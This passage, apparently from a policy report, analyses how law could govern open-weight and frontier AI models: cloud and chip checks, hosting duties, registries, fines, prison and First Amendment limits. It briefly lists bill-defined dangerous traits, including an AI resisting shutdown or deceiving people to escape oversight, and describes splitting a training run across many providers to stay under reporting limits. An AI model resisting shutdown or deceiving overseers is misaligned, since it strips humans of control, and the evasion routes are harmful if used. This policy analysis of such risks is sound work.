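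The threshold would cover the run of 10^25 in the table, which needs nearly four times as many chips as the threshold allows, but not the run of 10^24. Because it measures speed rather than total work, a customer could stay within it by renting 750 chips for a full year and still complete about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A rule meant to find large training runs should also count chip-hours over a longer period.

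A bigger gap for a rule that binds everyone is that sellers ask about a customer's nationality but not its model. Cedar could buy 10,000 chips for a data centre at home without anyone asking what it planned to train. A legislator could keep the record-keeping and apply it to any buyer of more than, say, 250 advanced chips. The rule would also have to cover resale, as rules for cars do, or an unregistered developer could buy chips second-hand.

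The present rule imposes delays and disclosure requirements on honest customers, especially data centres in the five countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since an earlier rule would have exempted small orders more than twice that size from licensing. The law firm also questions whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. Congress has not passed that bill. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule, so a legislator who wants supplier duties to last should put them in a statute.

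### Cloud providers

A cloud provider sees more than a chip seller because the chips stay in its buildings. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses at once and for how long. It can often tell from the traffic between chips whether they are working on a single job, but it can't tell what the model is for without looking at the customer's files.

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. BIS said the plan was meant to keep foreign hackers from using American infrastructure. Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreigners that could result in "the training of a large AI model" useful for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address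 Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the reporting requirement could cover every sufficiently large model, because the commerce secretary would set the technical limits later. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* noted that violators would face civil and criminal penalties.

The proposal appears to have stalled. The AGORA archive's copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists it as proposed and not finalised, and President Trump has revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Providers would need such a law much less if they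 already had a duty to report. This bill too will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

The November 2026 rule does bind some cloud providers. A foreign data centre that was already supplying substantial computing power to the restricted companies has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to continue. But the government would learn nothing from this rule, or from the 2024 proposal, about an American start-up training a dangerous model on American servers.

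A general rule could require providers to verify any customer, American or foreign, who uses more than 690,000 chip-hours in a year, which is enough for 10^24 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that much use costs about $1.4 million, so the provider probably already has a signed contract and a company name. The provider would report the name and the chip-hours to the regulator. Above a higher limit, the provider would have to refuse service until the customer showed that it had notified the regulator of the training run.

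Extending identity checks to small customers would achieve much less. If a check cost $5 (an invented figure), it would more than double the price of Dana's two hours. The provider would learn Dana's name, but the job would still look like thousands of others. Dana might also own a suitable chip and not need a provider.

### Model-hosting sites

A hosting site such as Hugging Face handles the finished model files, so it is the first supplier with a real chance of noticing Dana. It sees a model's weights and description, the account that uploaded them and the number of downloads, but it may know nothing about who is behind the account.

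The site could ask each uploader to name the original model and describe the changes, and check the answer. A cryptographic fingerprint would catch only exact copies of a banned file, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. But fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so software can often recognise the original model by comparing them. If the original was on an official list of models that are dangerous without their refusals, the site would hold the upload until someone had tested it.

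Such a list could be short, because most modified models descend from a few originals. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone form the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Evaluators could test the popular originals once, with refusals removed, and skip models derived from the harmless ones. Someone who fine-tuned a small model for translation would notice only an extra line on the upload page. Farah, who studies refusals, might wait several days for a decision.

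The check has to happen before the file becomes public, since strangers may copy it within minutes. Removing the file on official notice still helps, because it stops casual downloads and makes the model harder to find. But an uploader rejected by one site can try a foreign site or share the file directly between users' computers. The duty therefore works best against people who want a large audience or care about their reputation.

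Lawfare describes a blunter proposal, which would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions an option. A host facing that liability would probably delete every Chinese model, including thousands of harmless ones, while an American model as dangerous as any of them stayed online. Making hosts liable for ignoring a test result or an official notice would be fairer. Whether the law can restrict publishing weights at all also depends on whether they count as speech, which is unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections however that question is settled.

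### Companies that run published models

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Holding a model with a trillion one-byte weights in memory takes at least 13 H100s, so most users pay a company that has the machines. As the Manhattan Institute notes, any firm with servers can offer this service, and providers range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks.

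Companies that run other developers' models for customers see every request and answer, so they have nearly the same control as the developer of a closed model. A legislator could require them to use that control and forbid them to offer a model that had failed a required test. The duty would also cover foreign models, because an American company that runs a Chinese model must follow an American testing rule even if the laboratory that developed the model ignores it. According to National Law Review, Chinese models in mid-2026 processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models.

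Competition among these companies pushes prices toward the cost of computing, which leaves little money for monitoring. If only some of them monitored, customers looking for the lowest price and customers with something to hide would both choose the others, so the duty to monitor has to apply to all of them.

The main harm to honest customers is a loss of confidentiality. A hospital that sends patient notes to such a company doesn't want the company's staff reading them. Automated filters that keep nothing unless they find a serious warning sign would reduce the problem, though false alarms would still expose some records. A hospital could also take over the monitoring under its contract, since it knows its own doctors better than the company does. Neither kind of monitoring affects a user with 13 chips of their own, or anyone whose model is small enough to run on a laptop.

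### Where export controls can still work

Suppliers of models face export controls too, but they have hardly applied to open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it applied to models trained with 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. It also exempted a private model built from published weights if the further training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights.

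The government has since shown that it can restrict a closed model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. A second letter two weeks later let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with added safeguards.

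The legal basis is uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that letting a foreigner use Fable probably does not "release" the underlying technology, because the user never receives it. But the order worked in practice because one company controlled every copy. A similar letter to Cedar, sent after it had published its weights, would not have affected people who had already downloaded them.

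Khawam (2026) draws the same distinction in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, where he writes that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious candidate, since a foreign laboratory needs chips to train the model. Another is the period before publication, when a known company still holds the only copies. Once the weights are public, the only remaining chokepoints are the hosting sites and the companies that run models, which can reduce access but not end it.

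China may soon restrict AI models before their weights are published. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of these relate to AI. The technical thresholds for models include 10^26 operations, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The proposal would not restrict access through an app or a website. The consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters of the listed technologies already had to register before exporting, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, Beijing could block the release of a Chinese model that Washington has no power to stop.

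Export controls are also a poor fit for a general rule because they restrict only what foreigners can obtain. Just Security objects that controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check their users' identities, and would do little about misuse at home. If someone in Texas downloads a model from a developer in Ohio, for example, no export has taken place.

### Registration

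*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry that would make all these suppliers' jobs easier by letting them look up whether a model was legal. Hadfield first suggested it in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, arguing that governments "can't regulate what [they] can't see". She notes that the United States registers cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities but has no such system for AI models. New York's ownership statements come closest, but they cover only the largest developers.

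A developer that wanted to offer a frontier model in the country would have to register it and disclose the training compute, the number of weights, the amount and sources of the data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test, but it could face penalties for fraud or omissions. The information would go only to the government. Hadfield and her colleagues originally set the registration threshold just above the largest model of the time so that officials would learn about models nobody yet understood. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that threshold.

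Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered. A company that bought an unregistered model could face penalties, as employers can for failing to check that a new worker may legally work. Developers, including foreign ones, would have a reason to register even if the regulator did not know about them, because they could not lawfully sell an unregistered model and would lose their business customers. If officials discovered a serious danger in a model, they could suspend its registration, and every buyer would have to stop using it. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status each time a customer sends it a request.

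The proposal works best for models that somebody sells. If the threshold were low enough to include Cedar's model, a hospital would refuse it until Cedar registered. Dana's version has no commercial buyers, and the people who want a model without refusals won't check a registry. To reach her, a legislator would have to require hosting sites and companies that run models to check the registry too. A developer could register a modified model with the short form proposed earlier for Farah.

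Suspension is the most useful part of the scheme and also the riskiest. The June letter led Anthropic to switch off its models, but National Law Review notes that nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A registry would give officials the same power over every registered model, and a mistaken suspension could stop a hospital's software in the middle of a working day. The statute should require officials to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal. It should also give existing users time to switch to another model, except in an emergency.

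### Training spread over many sites

The duties on cloud providers assume that one provider sees most of a training run. Developers have usually put their chips in one place because the chips must constantly exchange adjustments to the weights. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and combine the results only occasionally, so slower connections are enough. For a model with 49 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one exchange involves about 98 gigabytes, which takes 13 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second. That delay is practical if the sites exchange results every few hours, but not every few seconds.

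The largest public projects of this kind are still small. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in November 2024, has 10 billion weights. Contributors on three continents trained it on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If such projects kept growing at that pace, they would reach the threshold in early 2028, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

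A volunteer project is also hard to keep secret, because it has to recruit people with chips. A regulator is more likely to miss one well-funded developer that quietly rents from many providers. A developer training with 29,000 chips would need 39 providers to rent no more than 750 chips from each. Each provider would see a customer large enough to verify but would not know about the other 38 providers.

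The November rule partly deals with this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. The definition works well for a single company with several sites. It is less clear how it applies when a customer links unrelated providers, none of which knows what the others supply. If all providers, including those abroad, reported large customers to one regulator, the regulator could add up each customer's chip-hours, as long as the customer used the same name everywhere or the providers checked who owned each company. People who used their own chips would not appear in anyone's records, and the regulator might not learn of their model until they uploaded it.

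### Privacy and competition

Civil liberties groups can object that duties on suppliers turn private businesses into informants. A record of who rents chips could reveal a company's unannounced product, and a record of requests to a model could reveal someone's illness. Officials might also use such records for purposes the legislature did not intend.

The reply depends on which records the law requires. Recording the names and chip-hours of customers who spend more than $1 million a year would expose few private individuals. Requests to a model are far more sensitive, so a legislator should make companies delete them quickly and require officials to get a warrant before reading them. Hadfield's comparison with tax returns is reassuring only if the registry is protected as well as tax returns are. A thief who copied the registry would learn which models had dangerous abilities and which developers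 had tested them badly.

The competition objection is at least as serious, because the biggest cloud providers also develop models or invest in companies that do. Discovery Loop, the start-up mentioned earlier, gets its computing from Alphabet, Google's parent company. If providers had to ask customers what they were training, a start-up might have to explain its plans to its strongest rival. A provider could also use the rule as an excuse to delay or refuse a competitor.

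Registration could avoid this problem. The customer would describe its plans to the regulator and give the provider only a registration number, which the provider could check without learning anything else. If a provider refuses a registered customer on safety grounds, the law should also require the provider to explain why, and should let the customer appeal.

Small suppliers would still find compliance harder than Amazon would. If the necessary software and staff cost $500,000 a year (another invented figure), that would be 5% of revenue for a hosting company with revenue of $10 million, but a negligible share of Amazon's. The regulator could narrow the difference by providing free software that checks registrations and recognises listed models, but suppliers would still need staff to handle appeals and unclear cases.

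Strict American checks may also drive developers to rent from providers in other countries. But most advanced chips depend on American technology, so the United States could make identity checks a condition of selling chips to foreign data centres, as it has begun to do for Chinese customers. Foreign governments may resent this, but some are already collecting information of their own. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

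A group without a legal entity faces a more basic problem, because a cautious provider may refuse any customer it can't match to a company record. The volunteers in group B, who fine-tuned company A's model on donated computing time, might find nobody willing to rent to them even though they had done nothing wrong. Legislators should let one named member register for the whole group and act as the regulator's contact if something goes wrong. They should also forbid suppliers to refuse customers merely for not being companies.

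## Penalties for individuals and foreign developers

If a hosting site refuses Dana's file, she can still share it directly with strangers, and after that the state can only punish her. Most penalties in laws for advanced AI are fines, and some proposals would also take away a company's licence to operate. These penalties work on a developer with money, a business to protect and assets in the country. But an individual may have little money and no licence to lose, and a foreign laboratory may keep all its assets abroad.

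### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). His model is about compensation for accidents, but much of it also applies to fines.

Suppose a developer can spend an amount x on precautions before publishing a model, and p(x) is the chance that the model then causes harm worth h. The expected cost to society is:

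x + p(x) × h

If the developer must pay for any harm but owns only A, which is less than h, the developer's own expected cost is:

x + p(x) × A

The developer therefore treats a disaster as though it cost A, and takes fewer precautions than society would want.

For example, suppose a $20,000 test reduces the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. The test prevents an expected $150,000 of harm, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with $50,000 can lose no more than that, so the test saves it an expected $750, and the developer has no financial reason to buy the test. Only developers with more than about $1.3 million would buy it.

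Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they failed to take proper care. Under that rule, a developer who tests owes nothing even if the model does harm, so testing removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay. This makes the test worth buying for anyone with more than $1 million, which might change Cedar's decision but not Dana's.

Making the test free would do more, because then even a $750 penalty would give Dana a reason to take it. She might still avoid it if she expected the model to fail and wanted to publish it anyway.

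A low chance of being caught weakens the deterrent further. If Dana has $50,000, she loses no more to a $1 million fine than to a $50,000 one. With a 5% chance of being caught, her expected loss is $2,500 either way. Economists often recommend raising fines to make up for poor detection. At 5%, the fine for a breach that does $1 million of harm would have to be $20 million, which she could not pay either.

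These figures somewhat understate the deterrent, because a fine can also come out of future wages. American bankruptcy law generally does not cancel fines owed to the government. A graduate student with no savings and a well-paid career ahead might therefore fear a $1 million fine much more than her bank balance suggests.

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by moving risky work into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies had multiplied in industries where workers faced long-term hazards, as one would expect if larger firms were avoiding liability. Defining the developer to include its affiliates makes it harder to avoid liability this way.

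### Fines in California and the EU

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect it.

The cap is also low for the companies it does cover. For a company earning $65 billion a year, $1 million is about 0.0015% of revenue, or roughly eight minutes of sales. Such a company probably cares more about the publicity and the risk that the state will count many violations.

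Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover above €500 million.

The next table applies both ceilings to three developers, as if each rule covered all of them. It assumes that each developer has a 5% chance of being caught and that Cedar has $2 million in assets.

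| Developer | Expected loss from a $1 million fine | Expected loss from the EU's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $65 billion in revenue | $50,000 | $97.5 million |
| Cedar, with $2 million in assets | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Dana, with $50,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Replacing California's maximum fine with the EU's would multiply the large company's expected loss by nearly 2,000 and would not affect Dana. The EU's maximum of €15 million would bankrupt Cedar. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 caps some other fines for small firms at the lower of two limits, but not the fines for general-purpose models. Cedar would still be unlikely to face the full amount, because the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

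Daily fines have a similar weakness. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would impose a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A large company would have a strong reason to end a violation quickly, but Dana would owe more than she owns on the first day, so leaving the model online for another month would cost her little more.

Legislators could require people to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before doing something risky, to make it more likely that they can pay for any harm they cause. Shavell and later writers considered both requirements. An insurer that had to pay for Cedar's mistakes would want to see Cedar's test results and could charge less for a safer model. However, insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing a rare catastrophe and might refuse to cover it. An asset requirement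 high enough to pay for one would exclude almost everyone except the largest companies. Neither requirement would affect a person who ignores the law.

The main argument for imprisoning individuals is that the punishment doesn't depend on their wealth. But prison is expensive, and a mistaken conviction does far more damage than a mistaken fine. Long sentences also deter people less than their length suggests. In his research review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Raising the maximum sentence from five years to 20 may not deter someone who thinks nobody will identify them.

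### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (S. 5493 in the Senate) relies heavily on prison sentences. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any "person or entity", so company size and affiliation make no difference.

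The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before formally introducing the bill on 23 September. The definition in the early summary included a system that matched or exceeded human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' press release, describes a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched human abilities would no longer meet the first test.

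A second ban covers less capable systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The most detailed account of the six listed characteristics is in Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, an article on a Spanish technology site. They are:

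- greatly speeding up AI research
- getting into protected infrastructure without permission
- resisting shutdown
- helping people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- improving itself autonomously
- deceiving people to escape oversight

This second ban appears to depend on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. If so, it could cover Cedar's second model, which failed the university's biology test. Because the ban includes possession, it could also apply to everyone who had downloaded the model.

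The pause, by contrast, depends on compute, and Teknófilo reports that the threshold of 10^25 operations would change annually. The ban on modifying such systems has an exception for removing a precursor characteristic or disabling the system. Nobody could deploy an advanced model that was still unpublished. A hospital could therefore apparently keep using an advanced model it already had, if the model had none of the six characteristics, but could not fine-tune it on patient notes.

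Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and that, after it ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. If only companies could get a charter, individuals and volunteer groups could not lawfully do the same work. A legislator who wants a rule for everyone should let them apply too.

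#### Who would go to prison

The bill would punish people according to their role. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly broke the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Teknófilo reports that other people would face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry, with a review process and possible exemptions for whistleblowers.

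If Alder's chief executive ordered a forbidden training run and a junior engineer carried it out, the chief executive could go to prison, while the engineer would be banned from the industry for ten years. If Dana recklessly broke the pause by fine-tuning a larger model at home, she could face the same sentence as the chief executive. This makes some sense, because Dana made the decision herself and the engineer may have had little say. An industry ban would also have little effect on Dana, who works in another field.

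The division works less well for people outside the authorised companies who did not make the decision. Teknófilo describes the second group facing prison as people outside those companies, which is broader than "unaffiliated individuals" and might include a junior employee of a start-up without a charter, or a volunteer who lent group B a chip. Either would have a defence if they had not been reckless. It would be fairer to reserve prison for people who controlled the weights or decided to train or publish the model, whether or not they belonged to a company.

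Companies could lose their authorisation, along with any assets and intellectual property connected to the violation, though they could appeal. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the phrase a harsher meaning, an order to dissolve the company and permanently end its business. Either penalty would deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A shell company set up for one training run would have little to lose from being dissolved, so deterrence in that case depends mainly on the personal penalties for decision-makers.

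#### Arguments for and against the bill

The sponsors argue that voluntary restraint has failed. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the proposed sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk, the office also cites companies' earlier statements that they would pause if their models became too hard to operate safely, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti similarly urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

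Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Speaking for himself, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support matters because they would bear some of the burden, but it does not show that the bill would prevent the catastrophe they fear.

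Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, including systems already in use. The first precursor characteristic is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

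The sponsors could reply that stopping such systems is the bill's purpose. Reason's objection is more persuasive as a complaint about vague criminal law. A person facing 20 years in prison should be able to tell beforehand whether an act is a crime, but almost any useful skill in a model "could lead to" superintelligence. The list of six helps, but terms such as "greatly accelerate" need a test and a passing score. The department could publish both before the criminal penalties took effect.

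Opponents also argue that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders told the Associated Press that both countries would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear arms. The bill would make international agreements official American policy, but it could not compel China to sign one. Teknófilo also warns that a new regulator might review models too superficially to improve safety, or so slowly that research would stall.

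The bill is still in committee in a Republican-controlled Congress and will probably lapse in January. Reason reports that Casar wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it could attract Republicans. The present bill uses that term only once, without defining it, so a narrower bill would need a definition before anyone could be punished under it.

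### A narrower offence in Britain

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would apply to any developer but cover very few models. British ministers often bring new offences into force some time after a bill becomes law, so this one may not apply yet even if the bill has passed.

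The offence has no threshold for compute or revenue, so a student with one chip could commit it as easily as a company. It covers only tools made or adapted for creating these images. Someone who publishes a general image model does not commit the offence merely because a stranger could misuse it, but someone who fine-tunes that model on abuse images does. The altered model may be good evidence of its purpose.

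Banning possession also lets police charge anyone who knowingly keeps a copy of the tool, even if its first publisher is anonymous. But the ban can obstruct people who need to check whether a model is dangerous. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to let authorised developers and child-protection groups test models for this ability.

A legislator could copy the form of this offence for tools adapted to help people make biological weapons, but it would not easily fit Dana's model. Removing refusals makes a model more likely to answer every kind of question, so nobody can tell from the file whether its maker wanted a weapon, a research subject or an assistant that refuses less often. A ban on possessing all such models would criminalise Farah and many other researchers. For these models, it is better to punish people who knowingly publish them without a required test.

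### Developers abroad

A country can apply its law to a foreign developer whose model is available to its residents, as the EU and several American states do, but it will have trouble collecting a fine if the developer keeps no money there. Courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties, and the uniform statute that most American states use for recognising foreign judgments excludes fines. If the European Commission fined a developer in Ohio, for example, the courts there might refuse to collect the fine.

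Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet, shows how a foreign developer can resist fines. Regulators in several European countries fined it under privacy law, including the Dutch regulator, which fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator noted that earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour and said it would examine whether the directors could be held personally liable. Directors who travel to Europe or own property there may be easier to penalise than the company.

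One remedy is to require foreign developers to appoint a local representative. Under the AI Act, most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint one before they enter the EU market. The representative keeps copies of the technical documents and answers the authorities' questions. If the provider breaks its duties, the representative must resign and notify the authorities. This gives regulators a local contact, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider rather than the representative.

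In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), a case under similar privacy rules, the High Court in London held that a claimant could not sue a foreign company's representative for the company's own breaches. A legislator who wants the representative to pay therefore has to write that into the statute. Few people would then accept the job without a deposit from the developer, which would at least put some money within the court's reach. A large laboratory could afford the deposit, but a foreign hobbyist might not be able to, and the rule would then in effect ban the hobbyist.

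Blocking a service is often quicker than collecting a fine. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind its chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order covered only the chatbot, so people could still download DeepSeek's open weights and run them elsewhere. Restrictions on suppliers can also put pressure on a foreign laboratory, but only while it needs what they supply.

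Criminal charges also have limits when the developer is abroad. Extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries, and few countries make it a crime to publish a model without testing it. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. An arrest warrant can keep a developer from travelling, which may matter to a scientist who attends conferences abroad but hardly at all to someone who never leaves their country. Governments that want to punish the same conduct everywhere would first have to agree on a common offence.

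### Anonymous publishers and remaining copies

Investigators have to identify an anonymous publisher before anyone can punish them. A court can order a hosting site to hand over its records on the publisher, but these may contain only a throwaway email address and the internet address of a privacy service. Careful publishers leave little other evidence, though people often reveal themselves by reusing a pseudonym or boasting to friends. If the chance of finding Dana fell from 5% to 0.5%, her expected loss would fall from $2,500 to $250.

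Finding Dana would not retrieve the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model. Within about a week, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and the files spread between users' computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove the ones people had already saved. A court order against Dana could not remove saved copies either, and a sentence would punish her without making the model less available.

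Penalties can still affect how many copies circulate. Suppose strangers download Dana's file 100 times an hour. About 100 copies remain if she removes it after an hour, and nearly 17,000 if she removes it after a week. A law could greatly reduce the penalty for a publisher who withdraws a model quickly and tells the regulator what the model can do. The reduction should shrink with every day of delay, so that a person who already owes more than she can pay still gains by acting.

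The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow action against the model itself. According to Teknófilo, the new department could have a model with a precursor characteristic disconnected from the internet, and disabled if nobody verified within 30 days that the characteristic was gone. This is possible for a closed model on Alder's servers, but if the model had been published, the department would have to find every owner of a copy, including those abroad.

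### Code as speech

In the United States, a developer punished for publishing a model may claim that the First Amendment protects the publication. The precedents come mostly from cases about encryption and cryptocurrency, and people often overstate what the courts decided.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers read and write. Officials told him he needed an export licence because the government then treated strong encryption as a munition. He sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech.

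In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him by two to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas, and the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The judges expressly did not hold that all software is speech, and they left open the status of object code, the version that a machine runs.

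The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2003, a judge dismissed what remained of the case after the government had indicated that it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein. The 1999 opinion is therefore an influential argument but not a binding precedent.

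Another appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled the other way in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did when run, not the ideas it expressed, and that such a law has to pass a less demanding test.

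The Tornado Cash cases concern a program that mixes cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. Thieves, including North Korean hackers, used it to hide stolen money. The Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Part of it was a set of "immutable smart contracts", programs on a public network that nobody, including their developers, could change or remove.

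Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It held that the sanctions statute covered only "property" and that nobody could own these particular programs, because nobody could keep others from using them. The court did not decide whether the programs were speech. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A developer might compare published weights to those programs, since nobody can withdraw either. The comparison is useful to a drafter mainly as a warning against applying old property statutes to new kinds of software. It would give Dana little protection against a rule about publishing models, because *Van Loon* was about the meaning of one word in one statute, and Congress could write a different law.

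Prosecutors separately charged one of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm. He argued that they were punishing him for writing code, but in September 2024 the trial judge let the charges proceed, treating the case as one about his conduct. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges, money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed.

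A jury's verdict does not settle a constitutional question for other courts. Prosecutors also accused Storm of running and profiting from a service around the program he published. His case is therefore closer to that of a company that operates a dangerous model than to that of Dana, who only uploads a file.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's source code, because people cannot read them to learn an idea. They are closer to object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, so a court might find some expression in publishing them. Farah's paper would be much better protected than her files, which is another reason to let her publish her findings while keeping the stripped model private.

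A legislator can prepare for either answer. The rule should depend on a model's measured danger, regardless of the opinions the model expresses. The pre-publication test needs a published passing score, a short deadline for the evaluators and a quick appeal to a judge, because the court in *Bernstein* struck down licensing rules for lacking such limits. Criminal penalties should apply only to people who knew about the duty or consciously disregarded a serious danger. A hobbyist who made an honest mistake would have to take the file down but would not go to prison.
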